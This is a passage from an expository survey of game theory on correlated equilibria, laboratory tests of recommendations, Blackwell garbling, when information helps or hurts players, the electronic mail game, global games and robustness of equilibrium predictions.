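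Aumann took this idea further by dropping the disturbances. Each player knows what it will do, and the equilibrium probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that choice. He thought mixed equilibria were rather special because players act as if they knew exactly what others believed about them. Correlated equilibria also allow uncertainty about those beliefs. In the three-card version of chicken, a player about to play hawk is certain that its opponent will play dove, while a player about to play dove gives that a probability of one half. An opponent about to play dove cannot tell which of these beliefs the player holds.

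This kind of correlation does not require contact between the players. Aumann imagines two people who went to the same business school. A third person who doesn't know what the school teaches may expect the two to act alike without having any idea what they will do.

### Do people follow recommendations?

Even when a mediator's advice forms a correlated equilibrium, there is another equilibrium in which players ignore it. If everyone else ignores the advice, it carries no information about what they will do, so no player has a reason to use it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people follow recommendations.

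Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, gave people private recommendations in a version of chicken. Two doves earned 39 each, two hawks earned 3 each, and when a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 48 and the dove 9. Three quarters of the time, the recommendations were hawk for one player and dove for the other. Otherwise, they were dove for both. Players who always followed them would average about 31, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium.

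People followed the advice roughly 80 per cent of the time, and earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff but less than they would have if everyone had always obeyed. They followed it more often when playing against a computer program that always obeyed. Cason and Sharma concluded that people disobeyed because they were unsure what the other person would do, rather than because they cared about the other person's earnings. The design left little margin for such doubts, because with these payoffs and odds a player who hears "dove" is exactly indifferent between obeying and disobeying even if the opponent is certain to obey.

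Since following the advice paid well in this experiment, people might have followed it because it promised more money. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this explanation with four sets of recommendations. Their 192 participants, mostly undergraduates, played chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 rounds with advice and 20 without. Two hawks earned nothing, two doves earned 7 each, and when a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 9 and the dove 3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player earns 5.4 on average.

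Participants knew the odds behind the recommendations and knew that they were free to ignore them. Each group received one of these sets:

| Recommendations | Correlated equilibrium? | Payoff if all obey | Advice followed | Expected if players ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good": hawk and dove 2/3, two doves 1/3 | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| "Nash": always one hawk and one dove | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
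| "Bad": hawk and dove 80%, two hawks 20% | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| "Very good": two doves 80%, hawk and dove 20% | No | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often players would have matched the advice by chance if they had played the mixed equilibrium. People followed the "good" and "Nash" recommendations much more often than this. They followed the "very good" recommendations, which would have earned players the most if both obeyed, only a little more often than chance. A player who heard "dove" could expect to earn 8 by playing hawk against an obedient opponent, but only 6.56 by obeying. In the last five rounds, people followed this advice only 51 per cent of the time.

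People's response to the "bad" recommendations is harder to explain. Obeying them is a best reply if the opponent obeys, but people followed them only slightly more often than chance. The size of the incentive cannot fully explain this. In both the "Nash" and "bad" sets, a player who hears "dove" knows that the other has heard "hawk", and gains 3 by obeying if the other obeys too. Yet people followed this advice 78 per cent of the time in the "Nash" set and 63 per cent in the "bad" set. Duffy and Feltovich concluded that people typically follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium and give higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria.

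Even with the "good" recommendations, players earned 5.44 on average, only slightly more than the 5.39 they averaged across all the rounds without recommendations. Both members of a pair followed their recommendations only 53 per cent of the time, and both played hawk in 14 per cent of encounters, although the mediator never recommended this.

More recent experiments suggest that the content and wording of advice also matter. Forges and Ray describe a 2024 study by Bone and colleagues, who chose payoffs so that players gained equally by obeying either private recommendation. People followed the advice to play dove 75 per cent of the time, but the advice to play hawk only 65 per cent. Forges and Ray also report that Anbarci and colleagues tested recommendations in coordination games where one player gains more than the other. People followed the advice less often when the payoffs were more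 unequal or when they lost less by ignoring it.

In theory, a mediator could replace the names of actions with any code without changing the information in the signals, as long as the players knew the odds. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, compared direct recommendations with messages that initially had no meaning. They used the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but disagree about how. More people coordinated when the messages named the actions, especially when they kept meeting new partners. The two theoretically equivalent information structures led to different behaviour because people first had to agree on what the coded messages meant.

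## Observing an opponent and being known to observe

In the last section, players received signals about a mediator's draw. A player may also see what its opponent has done. This always helps if the opponent cannot react to being watched, but can do harm if the opponent can react.

### Information for a single decision-maker

Suppose that player 2 in the running hawk-dove game faces an opponent that plays hawk with probability 3/4, regardless of what player 2 does or knows. With no information, player 2 earns an average of 0.75 from either hawk or dove. If player 2 sees the opponent's move first, it plays dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove, so it earns 6 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, or 1.5 on average.

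A less reliable observation is worth less. If a report of the move is correct with probability a, player 2 earns 1.5a on average by acting on it. This is 1.35 when the report is right 90 per cent of the time, 1.2 at 80 per cent, and 0.75 at 50 per cent, which is no better than having no report.

The 80 per cent report is a garbling of the 90 per cent one. Garbling means adding noise to a signal without looking at the state, which here is the opponent's move. Anyone who has the 90 per cent report can produce the other by reversing it one time in eight. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, give the formal definition. Let π(s | k) be the probability of signal s in state k. A second information structure π′ is a garbling of the first if there are fixed probabilities Q(s′ | s) such that, for every state k and signal s′, adding up over all signals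 s gives

π′(s′ | k) = Σ π(s | k) × Q(s′ | s).

The noise Q may depend on the original signal but not on the state.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one information structure is at least as good as another in every single-person decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The easy direction holds because someone with the better signal can add the noise privately and act as they would have with the worse one, so they cannot be worse off. The harder direction shows that if the second structure is not a garbling of the first, it does better in at least one decision problem.

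Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, neither a report of the cost of injury nor a report of the opponent's move is a garbling of the other, so which one a player should prefer depends on the decision.

### Watching an opponent who can react

Now let player 1 be an ordinary player with the usual payoffs. Player 1 moves first, and player 2 may or may not see the move before replying.

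| What player 2 sees | What player 1 believes | Player 1's choice | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Player 2 sees nothing | Hawk with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Player 1's move | Player 2 sees nothing | Hawk with probability 3/4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Player 1's move | Player 2 sees the move | Always hawk | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, player 2 watches in secret and doubles its payoff. Player 1 also gains, because player 2 never fights a hawk. In the third row, player 1 knows that player 2 is watching, so it expects 6 from playing hawk, since player 2 will back down, and 0 from playing dove, since player 2 will take the prize. Player 1 therefore plays hawk, and player 2 gets nothing. The payoff table is the same throughout, and player 2 observes the same thing in the last two rows.

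Player 1's belief is enough to cause this harm. If player 1 wrongly thought that player 2 was watching, it would still play hawk, and even if player 2 knew about the mistake, it could do no better than play dove and get 0.

Player 2 would like to threaten to fight regardless of what it sees. If player 1 believed the threat, it would play dove, and player 2 would get 6. But once player 2 has seen player 1 play hawk, it gets -1 from fighting and 0 from retreating, so player 1 has no reason to believe the threat. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players choose best replies even after moves that nobody expected. Player 2 would do better to avoid observing player 1's move, as long as player 1 knew it was doing so.

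The same thing happens to firms. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two firms that choose how much of a good to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose without seeing each other's output, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's choice, the first makes 6 units, as a monopolist would. The second firm's best choice is then to make 3 units, which earns it 9 and the first firm 18.

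Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that the value of information to a player may not be well defined when a game has several equilibria. In hawk-dove, open observation lowers player 2's payoff by 0.75 if the players would otherwise have reached the mixed equilibrium, by 6 if they would have expected player 2 to be the hawk, and by nothing if they would have expected player 2 to be the dove.

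### When the other player is unsure

Player 1 may suspect that player 2 is watching without being certain. Let r be the probability that player 2 can see the move. Both players know r, but only player 2 knows whether it can see. If it can, it plays the opposite of whatever player 1 has chosen. If it can't, it plays hawk with some probability q. For player 1, hawk then pays more than dove by

6r + (1 - r)(3 - 4q).

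Even if q is 1, this is 7r - 1, which is positive when r is above 1/7. So player 1 always plays hawk if it thinks the chance of being seen is above about 14 per cent, and player 2 gets 0 whether or not it can see.

When r is below 1/7, player 1 still plays hawk with probability 3/4 in one equilibrium. At r = 0.1, player 2 earns 1.5 if it can see, as it did when watching in secret. If it can't see, it earns 0.75 but plays hawk with probability 11/12 instead of 3/4. The chance that player 2 is watching makes hawk more attractive to player 1, and player 2's extra aggression when it can't see offsets this. It also reduces player 1's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.225.

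In this game, a player 2 who can see never does worse than one who can't. Abraham Neyman argued in *The positive value of information* (1991) that this is the right comparison. The usual examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games, one in which everyone knows that a player is informed and one in which everyone knows that it isn't. Neyman argued that the two situations should instead be parts of one larger game. If only one player's information improves in that game, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

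In Neyman's result, the harm comes from what other players know. Being able to see does not harm player 2 at any fixed r, but player 2 does worse when r rises from 0 to 1 because player 1 changes its behaviour.

### Unreliable views of the first move

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a little noise in observing the first move can eliminate the first player's advantage. In the example of the two firms, if the second firm is certain what the first has produced, it will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error. The first firm then gains nothing by producing more than 4 units to influence the second. The only equilibrium without randomizing is therefore the one in which both make 4 units, as they would if neither could see the other's output.

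Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that Bagwell had no good reason to set aside mixed equilibria. They showed that, under certain conditions, the first player keeps nearly all of its advantage in one of these equilibria when the noise is small. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Huck and Müller tested the two predictions with a game based on rivalry between firms. Each of three groups had 20 first movers, who chose between a high output that exploits the advantage and the output they would choose without it. They played five rounds, facing a different opponent in each round.

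| Chance of a wrong report | First movers choosing high output in round 1 | In round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10 per cent noise, people at first behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted, but in both noisy groups they moved towards the high output as they gained experience. Huck and Müller think some people in the group without noise switched because they were bored. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studied contests in which the second player can pay for a more precise view of the first move, and found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of moving first.

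Noise has a different effect in hawk-dove, because player 1 playing hawk and player 2 playing dove is already an equilibrium when player 2 sees nothing. Noise cannot remove this equilibrium, but it restores others that perfect observation rules out. For example, if player 2 is certain that player 1 will play dove, it can treat a report of "hawk" as an error and play hawk anyway. Player 1 then does best to play dove. With perfect observation, player 2 would know that player 1 had played hawk and would respond with dove.

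### Information that everyone would pay to avoid

Information can also make all players worse off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed this for people who trade to protect themselves against risk. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and one farmer will harvest 200 units of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, while a second farmer will harvest the reverse. If they agree in advance to share the total equally, each is sure of 140.

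If someone announces the weather before the farmers can agree to share, the farmer who is about to harvest 200 has no reason to do so. Each farmer then faces an even chance of 200 or 80. With the logarithmic utility that Hirshleifer used in his own example, this gamble is worth the same as a certain 126.5 units. Each farmer would therefore give up to 13.5 units to keep the forecast secret until they had agreed.

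A farmer who was the only one to learn the forecast would gain from it. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, identical traders own claims to 200 units of corn in one future state and 80 in another. A trader who secretly learns that the first state will occur can sell the claims for the second state, which only that trader knows are worthless, at the market price and consume 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns it, prices adjust and each trader still consumes 200, so the group as a whole should pay nothing for the news. When traders have different risks to share, as the farmers do, public news leaves them worse off.

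News does not cause this harm if people can trade before it arrives, which Hirshleifer considered the more realistic case. Public news can also be useful if people still have time to change what they produce. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, adds that traders with different private information may disagree about what assets are worth, which discourages them from sharing risk. Better information can then help them by narrowing the disagreement.

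Hatchondo also cites a survey of people with relatives who carried a mutation linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Of those interviewed, 57 per cent declined a free genetic test, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

The effect can also occur without trade or insurance. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes a card game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). A card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 announces a guess, then player 2 does. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

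If neither has seen the card, player 2 names the opposite colour to player 1, and each expects $3. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and get only $2. The cases in which just one player has seen the card, and both know this, complete the picture:

| Who has seen the card | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Only player 1 | $2 | $2 |
| Only player 2 | $1 | $4 |
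| Both | $2 | $2 |

When player 2 knows that only player 1 has seen the card, player 2 copies player 1's guess, and player 1's payoff falls from $3 to $2. If player 1 had looked in secret, player 2 would have named the opposite colour and player 1 would have won $6.

The players would have trouble staying ignorant. Suppose each decides whether to look at the card, and both learn who has looked before guessing. If neither looks, player 2 can gain $1 by looking. Player 1 then does better to look as well, getting $2 instead of $1. Each player ends up with $2, but would have had $3 if they could have agreed not to look.

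### Games in which information cannot hurt

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that such games have a unique equilibrium payoff, called the value, and that receiving more information never lowers a player's payoff.

The value is also the most a player can guarantee itself. A player with extra information can still use its old strategy, which guarantees the same amount even if the opponent knows about the information. In hawk-dove, by contrast, player 2 can guarantee itself only 0, by playing dove. Its equilibrium payoff of 0.75 depended on player 1 sometimes playing dove, and player 1 stopped doing so when it knew player 2 was watching.

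Bertschinger and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that in nearly every game, including zero-sum games, some small change reduces a player's information and raises its payoff. They measure information with a single number, such as how much a signal reduces uncertainty on average, and allow changes other than garbling. The rank of a playing card reduces uncertainty about the card more than its colour does, but only the colour helps someone betting on red or black. A player who exchanged rank for colour would have less information by this measure and a better payoff.

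Information is also safe when players' interests coincide. Bassan and colleagues consider games in which, given what players know, one achievable set of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. They prove that these payoffs can occur in a Nash equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with coarser information gives anyone more. The two copies of Wei Dai's program play such a game. Both can get $10 when they know their numbers, and neither could get more without knowing them.

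This guarantee applies only to the best equilibrium. If both copies ignored their numbers and tossed coins, neither could gain by changing alone, and they would still average $5. The condition is also hard to relax, because if the achievable payoffs force any trade-off between players, Bassan and colleagues can construct a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with coarser information to every equilibrium with finer information.

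### Ranking and measuring information in zero-sum games

More information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, so Blackwell's ranking can be extended to these games. In 2008 Marcin Pęski found exactly when player 1 does at least as well with information structure u as with v in every zero-sum game. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault restate his criterion in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021): some garbling of player 1's signal in u must produce the same information structure as some garbling of player 2's signal in v.

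The condition is sufficient because garbling player 1's signal in u cannot raise player 1's payoff, and garbling player 2's signal in v cannot lower it. Both garblings give the same result, so u is at least as good for player 1 as v. Pęski proved that the condition is also necessary.

Suppose that each player receives an independent report of a coin toss. Player 1 would rather have a 90 per cent accurate report and face an opponent with an 80 per cent accurate one than the reverse. But if both reports improve from 80 to 90 per cent, player 1 gains in games where the outcome depends on its own knowledge and loses in games where the outcome depends on player 2's.

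Gensbittel and colleagues measure how much a difference in information can matter. They define the value-based distance between two information structures as the largest difference in value that any zero-sum game with payoffs between -1 and 1 can produce. They also found an equivalent calculation that doesn't require searching through every possible game. Let D(u, v) be the smallest total difference in probabilities between u and v that can be achieved by garbling player 1's signal in u and player 2's signal in v. This is the most that player 1 could gain by moving from u to v, so the distance is the larger of D(u, v) and D(v, u).

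For example, suppose player 1's report of a fair coin improves from 60 to 80 per cent accuracy while player 2 sees nothing. The probability of each of the four combinations of coin and report changes by 0.1, for a total of 0.4, and garbling cannot reduce this total. In a game that gives player 1 a payoff of 1 for guessing the coin correctly and -1 for guessing wrong, player 1's average payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This gain of 0.4 is the most the improvement can be worth in any zero-sum game with payoffs between -1 and 1.

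The distance between any two information structures is also at most 2(1 - p), where p is the prior probability of the most likely state. This limit is 1 for a fair coin but only 0.2 for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, because a player who knows only these probabilities can already guess the second coin well.

Signals that only help players coordinate have no value in zero-sum games. Gensbittel and colleagues consider extra signals from which, taken separately, neither player can learn anything about the state or the other's existing information. Such signals don't change the value of the game, even if they are closely related to each other. Role labels are an example. They helped in hawk-dove by preventing fights, but players in a zero-sum game have no shared loss to avoid.

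Small gaps in knowledge also have little effect on the value of a zero-sum game. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 - ε, each player assigns probability at least 1 - ε to the state its signal indicates. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that the players' information is then within a distance of 20ε from common knowledge, in which everyone knows the state, knows that the others know it, and so on. If ε = 0.001, the game's value differs by at most 0.02 from its value under common knowledge. The result depends on the players' interests being opposed, and fails in some games where players gain by coordinating.

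## Small differences in what players believe about each other

Small gaps in players' knowledge of each other have little effect in zero-sum games, but when players gain by coordinating, even a remote doubt can change what they do. Two players may each know the payoffs and know that the other knows them, yet still be unable to act as they would if the payoffs were common knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

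The best-known example comes from Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. The numbers below are from a version by Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, published in 2007. Each player either attacks or holds back:

| | Both attack | Attack alone | Hold back |
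|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0.4 | -0.6 | 0 |
| Bad state | -0.4 | -1.4 | 0 |

The two states are equally likely, and only player 1 sees which has occurred. If the state is good, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message. Player 2's computer automatically confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, then chooses an action.

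If the good state were common knowledge, both players could attack in equilibrium and earn 0.4 each. In the email game, nobody ever attacks:

1. If the state is bad, player 1 holds back, because attacking would lose at least 0.4.
2. If player 2 has received nothing, either the state is bad or the first message got lost. The bad state is twice as likely (1/2 against 1/4), and player 1 holds back in it. Attacking would therefore earn player 2 at most -0.8 on average, so player 2 holds back.
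3. If player 1 knows that the state is good but has had no reply, either its message or player 2's reply got lost. The chance that its own message got lost is 2/3, and in that case player 2 has received nothing and holds back. Attacking would earn player 1 at most (1/3)(0.4) - (2/3)(0.6), or about -0.27, so player 1 holds back.
4. If player 2 has received one message but no answer to its reply, the chance that the reply got lost is again 2/3. Player 1 would then have had no reply and would hold back, so player 2 does too. The same calculation applies to every longer exchange.

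A player whose count has reached 20 knows that the state is good, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through 20 levels. The player still holds back, just as a player who has received nothing does.

More reliable messages would not help. If each message fails with probability ε, a player waiting for a reply believes with probability 1/(2 - ε), which is more than half, that its last message got lost. In the good state, the payoff from attacking is 0.4 minus the probability that the other player holds back, so the expected payoff is still negative. With a failure rate of one in a million, the computers would exchange about a million messages on average, and the players would still hold back.

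The induction depends on the payoffs, however. Suppose that in the good state a joint attack had a payoff of 0.6 and a lone attack -0.4. If messages failed less than a third of the time, player 1 would be willing to attack without a reply, as long as player 2 attacked on receiving the first message, so the induction would stop at the third step.

*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to messages with more realistic timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

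### Slightly noisy payoffs

In the email game, the players' doubts come from lost messages. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and similar doubts arise because each player privately observes the payoffs with a small error.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through an example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Each player gets θ if both attack, a player who attacks alone gets θ - 1, and a player who holds back gets 0. Setting θ = 0.4 gives the good state of the email game. If both players know θ exactly, attacking is dominant when θ is above 1 and holding back is dominant when it is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to attack and also for both to hold back.

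Now suppose each player sees θ plus an independent, normally distributed error, and no value of θ is more likely than another beforehand. A player who reads a value below 0 holds back. A player who reads a value just above 0 expects almost nothing from a joint attack and thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other player has read a value below 0. It therefore holds back too, which makes players with slightly higher readings hold back. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first round of this reasoning raises the limit for holding back from 0 to about 0.15, the second to 0.25 and the third to 0.31, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.5. Similarly, players with readings above 1 attack, and the same reasoning lowers the limit for attacking from 1 to 0.5. The only strategy left is to attack when the reading is above 0.5.

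This threshold is the same however small the errors are. A player whose reading is exactly at the threshold thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the surviving action is the best reply to an opponent who chooses either action with equal probability. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, such an action is called risk-dominant. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves that as the errors shrink to zero, players must follow the risk-dominance criterion in two-player, two-action games, including asymmetric ones.

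Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that in asymmetric games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses that the two players would suffer if each changed its action alone.

To apply this to hawk-dove, let player 1 have a prize V₁ and an injury cost C₁, and player 2 have V₂ and C₂, with each prize smaller than the player's own injury cost. If player 1 is the hawk and player 2 the dove, player 1 would lose V₁/2 by switching to dove and player 2 would lose (C₂ - V₂)/2 by switching to hawk. For the reverse equilibrium we swap the numbers. Player 1 is therefore the hawk in the risk-dominant equilibrium if

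V₁(C₂ - V₂) > V₂(C₁ - V₁), which simplifies to V₁/C₁ > V₂/C₂.

The player with the higher ratio of prize V to injury cost C plays hawk. For example, if player 1 has a prize of 6 and a cost of 8, and player 2 has a prize of 10 and a cost of 20, the product of the players' losses from deviating is 15 in the equilibrium where player 1 plays hawk and 5 in the one where player 2 does. Player 2 therefore retreats although its prize is larger. A player is willing to fight as long as the probability of meeting a hawk is at most V/C, so the player who can tolerate more risk wins the prize.

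Here the payoffs determine who fights, even if the two ratios differ only slightly, whereas a role label can support either convention. If the ratios are equal, the products are also equal and risk dominance favours neither player.

The deletion also requires states in which one action is dominant. Hawk is dominant if the prize exceeds the cost of injury, and dove is dominant if the prize is negative, like a territory that takes more to hold than it yields. If the players were certain that every prize lay between 0 and the cost of injury, each action would be a best reply to the other in every state, and they could delete nothing.

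The kind of noise matters as well. Weinstein and Yildiz describe a case, based on earlier work by Morris and Shin, in which players also see a public signal of θ. A very favourable public signal moves the threshold for attacking towards 0 and a very unfavourable one moves it towards 1, so vanishing noise of this kind can select either equilibrium, even though the players' private signals are much more accurate.

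### Fear of a hostile opponent

When noise vanishes, each player becomes almost certain of the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, doubt that this fits most real conflicts, since a country's leader can hardly be sure what war would cost the enemy. In their model, each player knows its own hostility h but may be very unsure of its opponent's. If the opponent plays hawk with probability q, a player gains

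h + (d - c)q

by playing hawk instead of dove. Here c is the cost of meeting a hawk for a player who is also a hawk, and d is the cost for a dove.

If d is larger than c, a player has more reason to fight when its opponent is likely to fight, so fear can make fighting spread. Suppose d - c is 4 and each player's hostility is equally likely to be anywhere between -4 and 1. Only the 20 per cent of players with positive hostility want to fight a peaceful opponent. But everyone then faces at least a 20 per cent chance of meeting an opponent who fights, so players with hostility above -0.8 fight too. This raises the share who fight to 36 per cent, and repeating the same reasoning raises it to 49 per cent, then 59, and eventually to everyone. Yet four fifths of the players would have preferred peace if they could have been sure their opponent would not fight.

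Very peaceful players can stop this process. If hostility ranges from -5 to 1, one player in six would never fight. Their presence reassures players who are almost as peaceful. In the only equilibrium, half of all players fight.

In hawk-dove, c is larger than d, so an aggressive opponent is a reason to retreat. In the running example, the payoff from hawk exceeds the payoff from dove by 3 - 4q, so h is 3 and c - d is 4. Now suppose each player's hostility is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, so that the average is still 3. The third of players above 4 always play hawk. Knowing this, players below 1.33 play dove. At most 78 per cent of players can then be hawks, so everyone above 3.11 plays hawk. Repeating this reasoning brings the two limits together at 2.4, so each player plays hawk with probability 0.6.

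This is the only equilibrium, so role labels no longer matter. If owners tried to claim the prize by convention, a third of intruders would fight anyway, the least hostile owners would retreat, and the owners' advantage would disappear. Animals that might become enraged have a similar effect in Nalebuff and Riley's analysis of the war of attrition.

This happens only if the uncertainty is large enough. *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2007) shows that when hostility is independent and evenly spread, the equilibrium is unique if the range of hostility is wider than the difference between c and d, which is 4 here. If hostility ranged only from 2 to 4, owners could always fight and intruders could always retreat, or the reverse.

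Correlation between the players' hostility also makes a unique equilibrium less likely in hawk-dove. If both sides want the same oil field, a player who values it little will think its opponent probably values it little too, and will be less afraid of meeting a determined hawk. Baliga and Sjöström find several equilibria when private differences are small and the players are nearly alike. The equilibrium can again be unique if one player is publicly known to be more hostile, by more than the private differences could offset. The more hostile player then plays hawk unless dove is dominant for it, and the other plays dove unless hawk is dominant for it. This agrees with the risk-dominance result, because as the noise shrinks, any fixed difference between the players eventually outweighs it.

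In hawk-dove games, a reputation for hostility intimidates the less hostile player. When fear drives the conflict, it can instead make the less hostile player more willing to fight than the other, because that player feels more threatened.

### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

In hawk-dove, we can make either action the only rationalizable one by changing a belief far up the hierarchy. Suppose player 1 believes that the prize is 6 and injury costs 8, as usual, but thinks that player 2 believes the cost is only 4. Player 1 then expects player 2 to always play hawk, so dove is player 1's only rationalizable action.

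Suppose instead that player 1 thinks player 2 believes the usual payoffs but expects player 1 to believe the cost is 4. Player 2 would then expect player 1 to play hawk and would play dove, so player 1 must play hawk. Each time we move the mistaken belief up a level, player 1's action reverses. Player 1 must play dove if the mistaken belief first appears at the hundredth order of beliefs, and hawk if it first appears at the hundred-and-first. These two versions of player 1 have the same beliefs through the first 99 orders, but each has only one rationalizable action, and the two actions are opposite.

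Weinstein and Yildiz proved that if an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types and states, then for any number k there is another type whose first k orders of beliefs are almost the same and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only rationalizable one after any sufficiently small further change in beliefs. They use a permissive definition of rationalizability called interim correlated rationalizability.

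The theorem requires a richness condition, which is that every action is strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. The proof starts from types who are certain of such payoffs, as in the hawk-dove example, where believing that the cost is 4 makes hawk dominant. It then builds types who expect to meet these first types, types who expect to meet the second types, and so on.

The players can share a prior and have no mistaken beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz replace the bad state in the email game with one in which attacking is dominant (θ = 1.2), and the same induction then leads every player to attack. A player who has counted 20 messages must attack in this game and hold back in the original, although the player's beliefs are the same in both games through 20 orders. The induction to attack works only if messages fail more than a third of the time, whereas the original induction to hold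 back works at any failure rate because holding back is risk-dominant at θ = 0.4.

An analyst who knows only finitely many orders of players' beliefs, even very accurately, therefore can't make firmer predictions by using a stricter concept such as Nash equilibrium. The only predictions sure to survive small errors about beliefs are those that hold for every rationalizable action. In the running hawk-dove game, every action is rationalizable, so the analyst can't rule any out. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz extended the result to repeated games, where a small change in beliefs can make any feasible, individually rational payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

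One reply is that the richness condition allows too much, because it amounts to dropping every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers this an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For instance, if everyone knows that no possible payoffs make dove dominant, an analyst should be able to use that fact. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, question the result in a different way, by allowing players to be slightly naive.

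### Beliefs that are close enough

Another response is to define closeness differently. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed replacing common knowledge with common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. This definition allows some doubt at each level, but the condition must hold at every level, however high.

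With the email game's payoffs, a player who knows that the state is good will attack if they think the other is at least 60 per cent likely to attack. However many messages get through, the good state never becomes common belief at the 60 per cent level, because whatever message count is the signal to attack, a player who has only just reached it thinks that the other probably has not.

Suppose instead that a mediator sends each player one message when the state is good, and each message independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. A player who receives the message thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other has too. If both attack on receiving it, an attack pays 0.4 - 0.1, or 0.3 on average. The plan works at failure rates of up to 40 per cent, so one message to each player helps them coordinate more than a million confirmations would, even though neither ever knows that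 the other knows the state. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies a similar mediator and also finds that players can coordinate if the failure rate is below a limit set by the payoffs.

Seeing what others are doing can have a similar effect. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019), an attack, such as a bank run, succeeds if the share of people who join exceeds the strength of the status quo. Each person has a noisy private reading of that strength and another of how many people are attacking. If the error in the second reading is always less than half the population, everyone can tell a full attack from no attack. There are then infinitely many equilibria, each with a different level of strength below which everyone attacks. Precise private information about actions thus brings back the multiple equilibria that precise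 private information about payoffs eliminates.

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris developed a test of robustness that also depends on how probable the unusual payoffs are. A prediction passes if every game in which the assumed payoffs are very likely has an equilibrium close to that prediction. The email game in which everyone attacks does not count as nearby by this standard, because the players start with only an even chance of the assumed payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this approach suits situations in which players really did start from a known lottery, but they object that in many situations there was no such lottery and players simply hold the beliefs they do.

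*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends the test to games in which players are already unsure of the payoffs. In its first example, two players succeed by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which has occurred, so any pair of actions succeeds half the time. Morris and Ui then add a third state, with a tiny probability, in which one player has a dominant action. They also give the players signals linked in a chain like that of the email game. Repeatedly deleting dominated actions now leaves each player with only one action for each signal, and as the probability of the third state approaches zero, the players succeed every time. Yet each player, seeing only its own signal, still thinks the two original states are equally likely. No equilibrium of the original game produces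 this result, so a robust prediction has to allow for hidden correlation between players' signals.

Their main result applies most simply to games with a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The outcomes that maximize the expected potential are robust as a group, meaning that every sufficiently close game has an equilibrium near one of them. Hawk-dove has a potential of 0 for two doves, 3 for a hawk and a dove, and 2 for two hawks. Every sufficiently close game therefore has an equilibrium in which nearly all encounters pair a hawk with a dove. The potential is the same whichever player is the hawk, so the result doesn't determine which one it will be.

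### How far people reason

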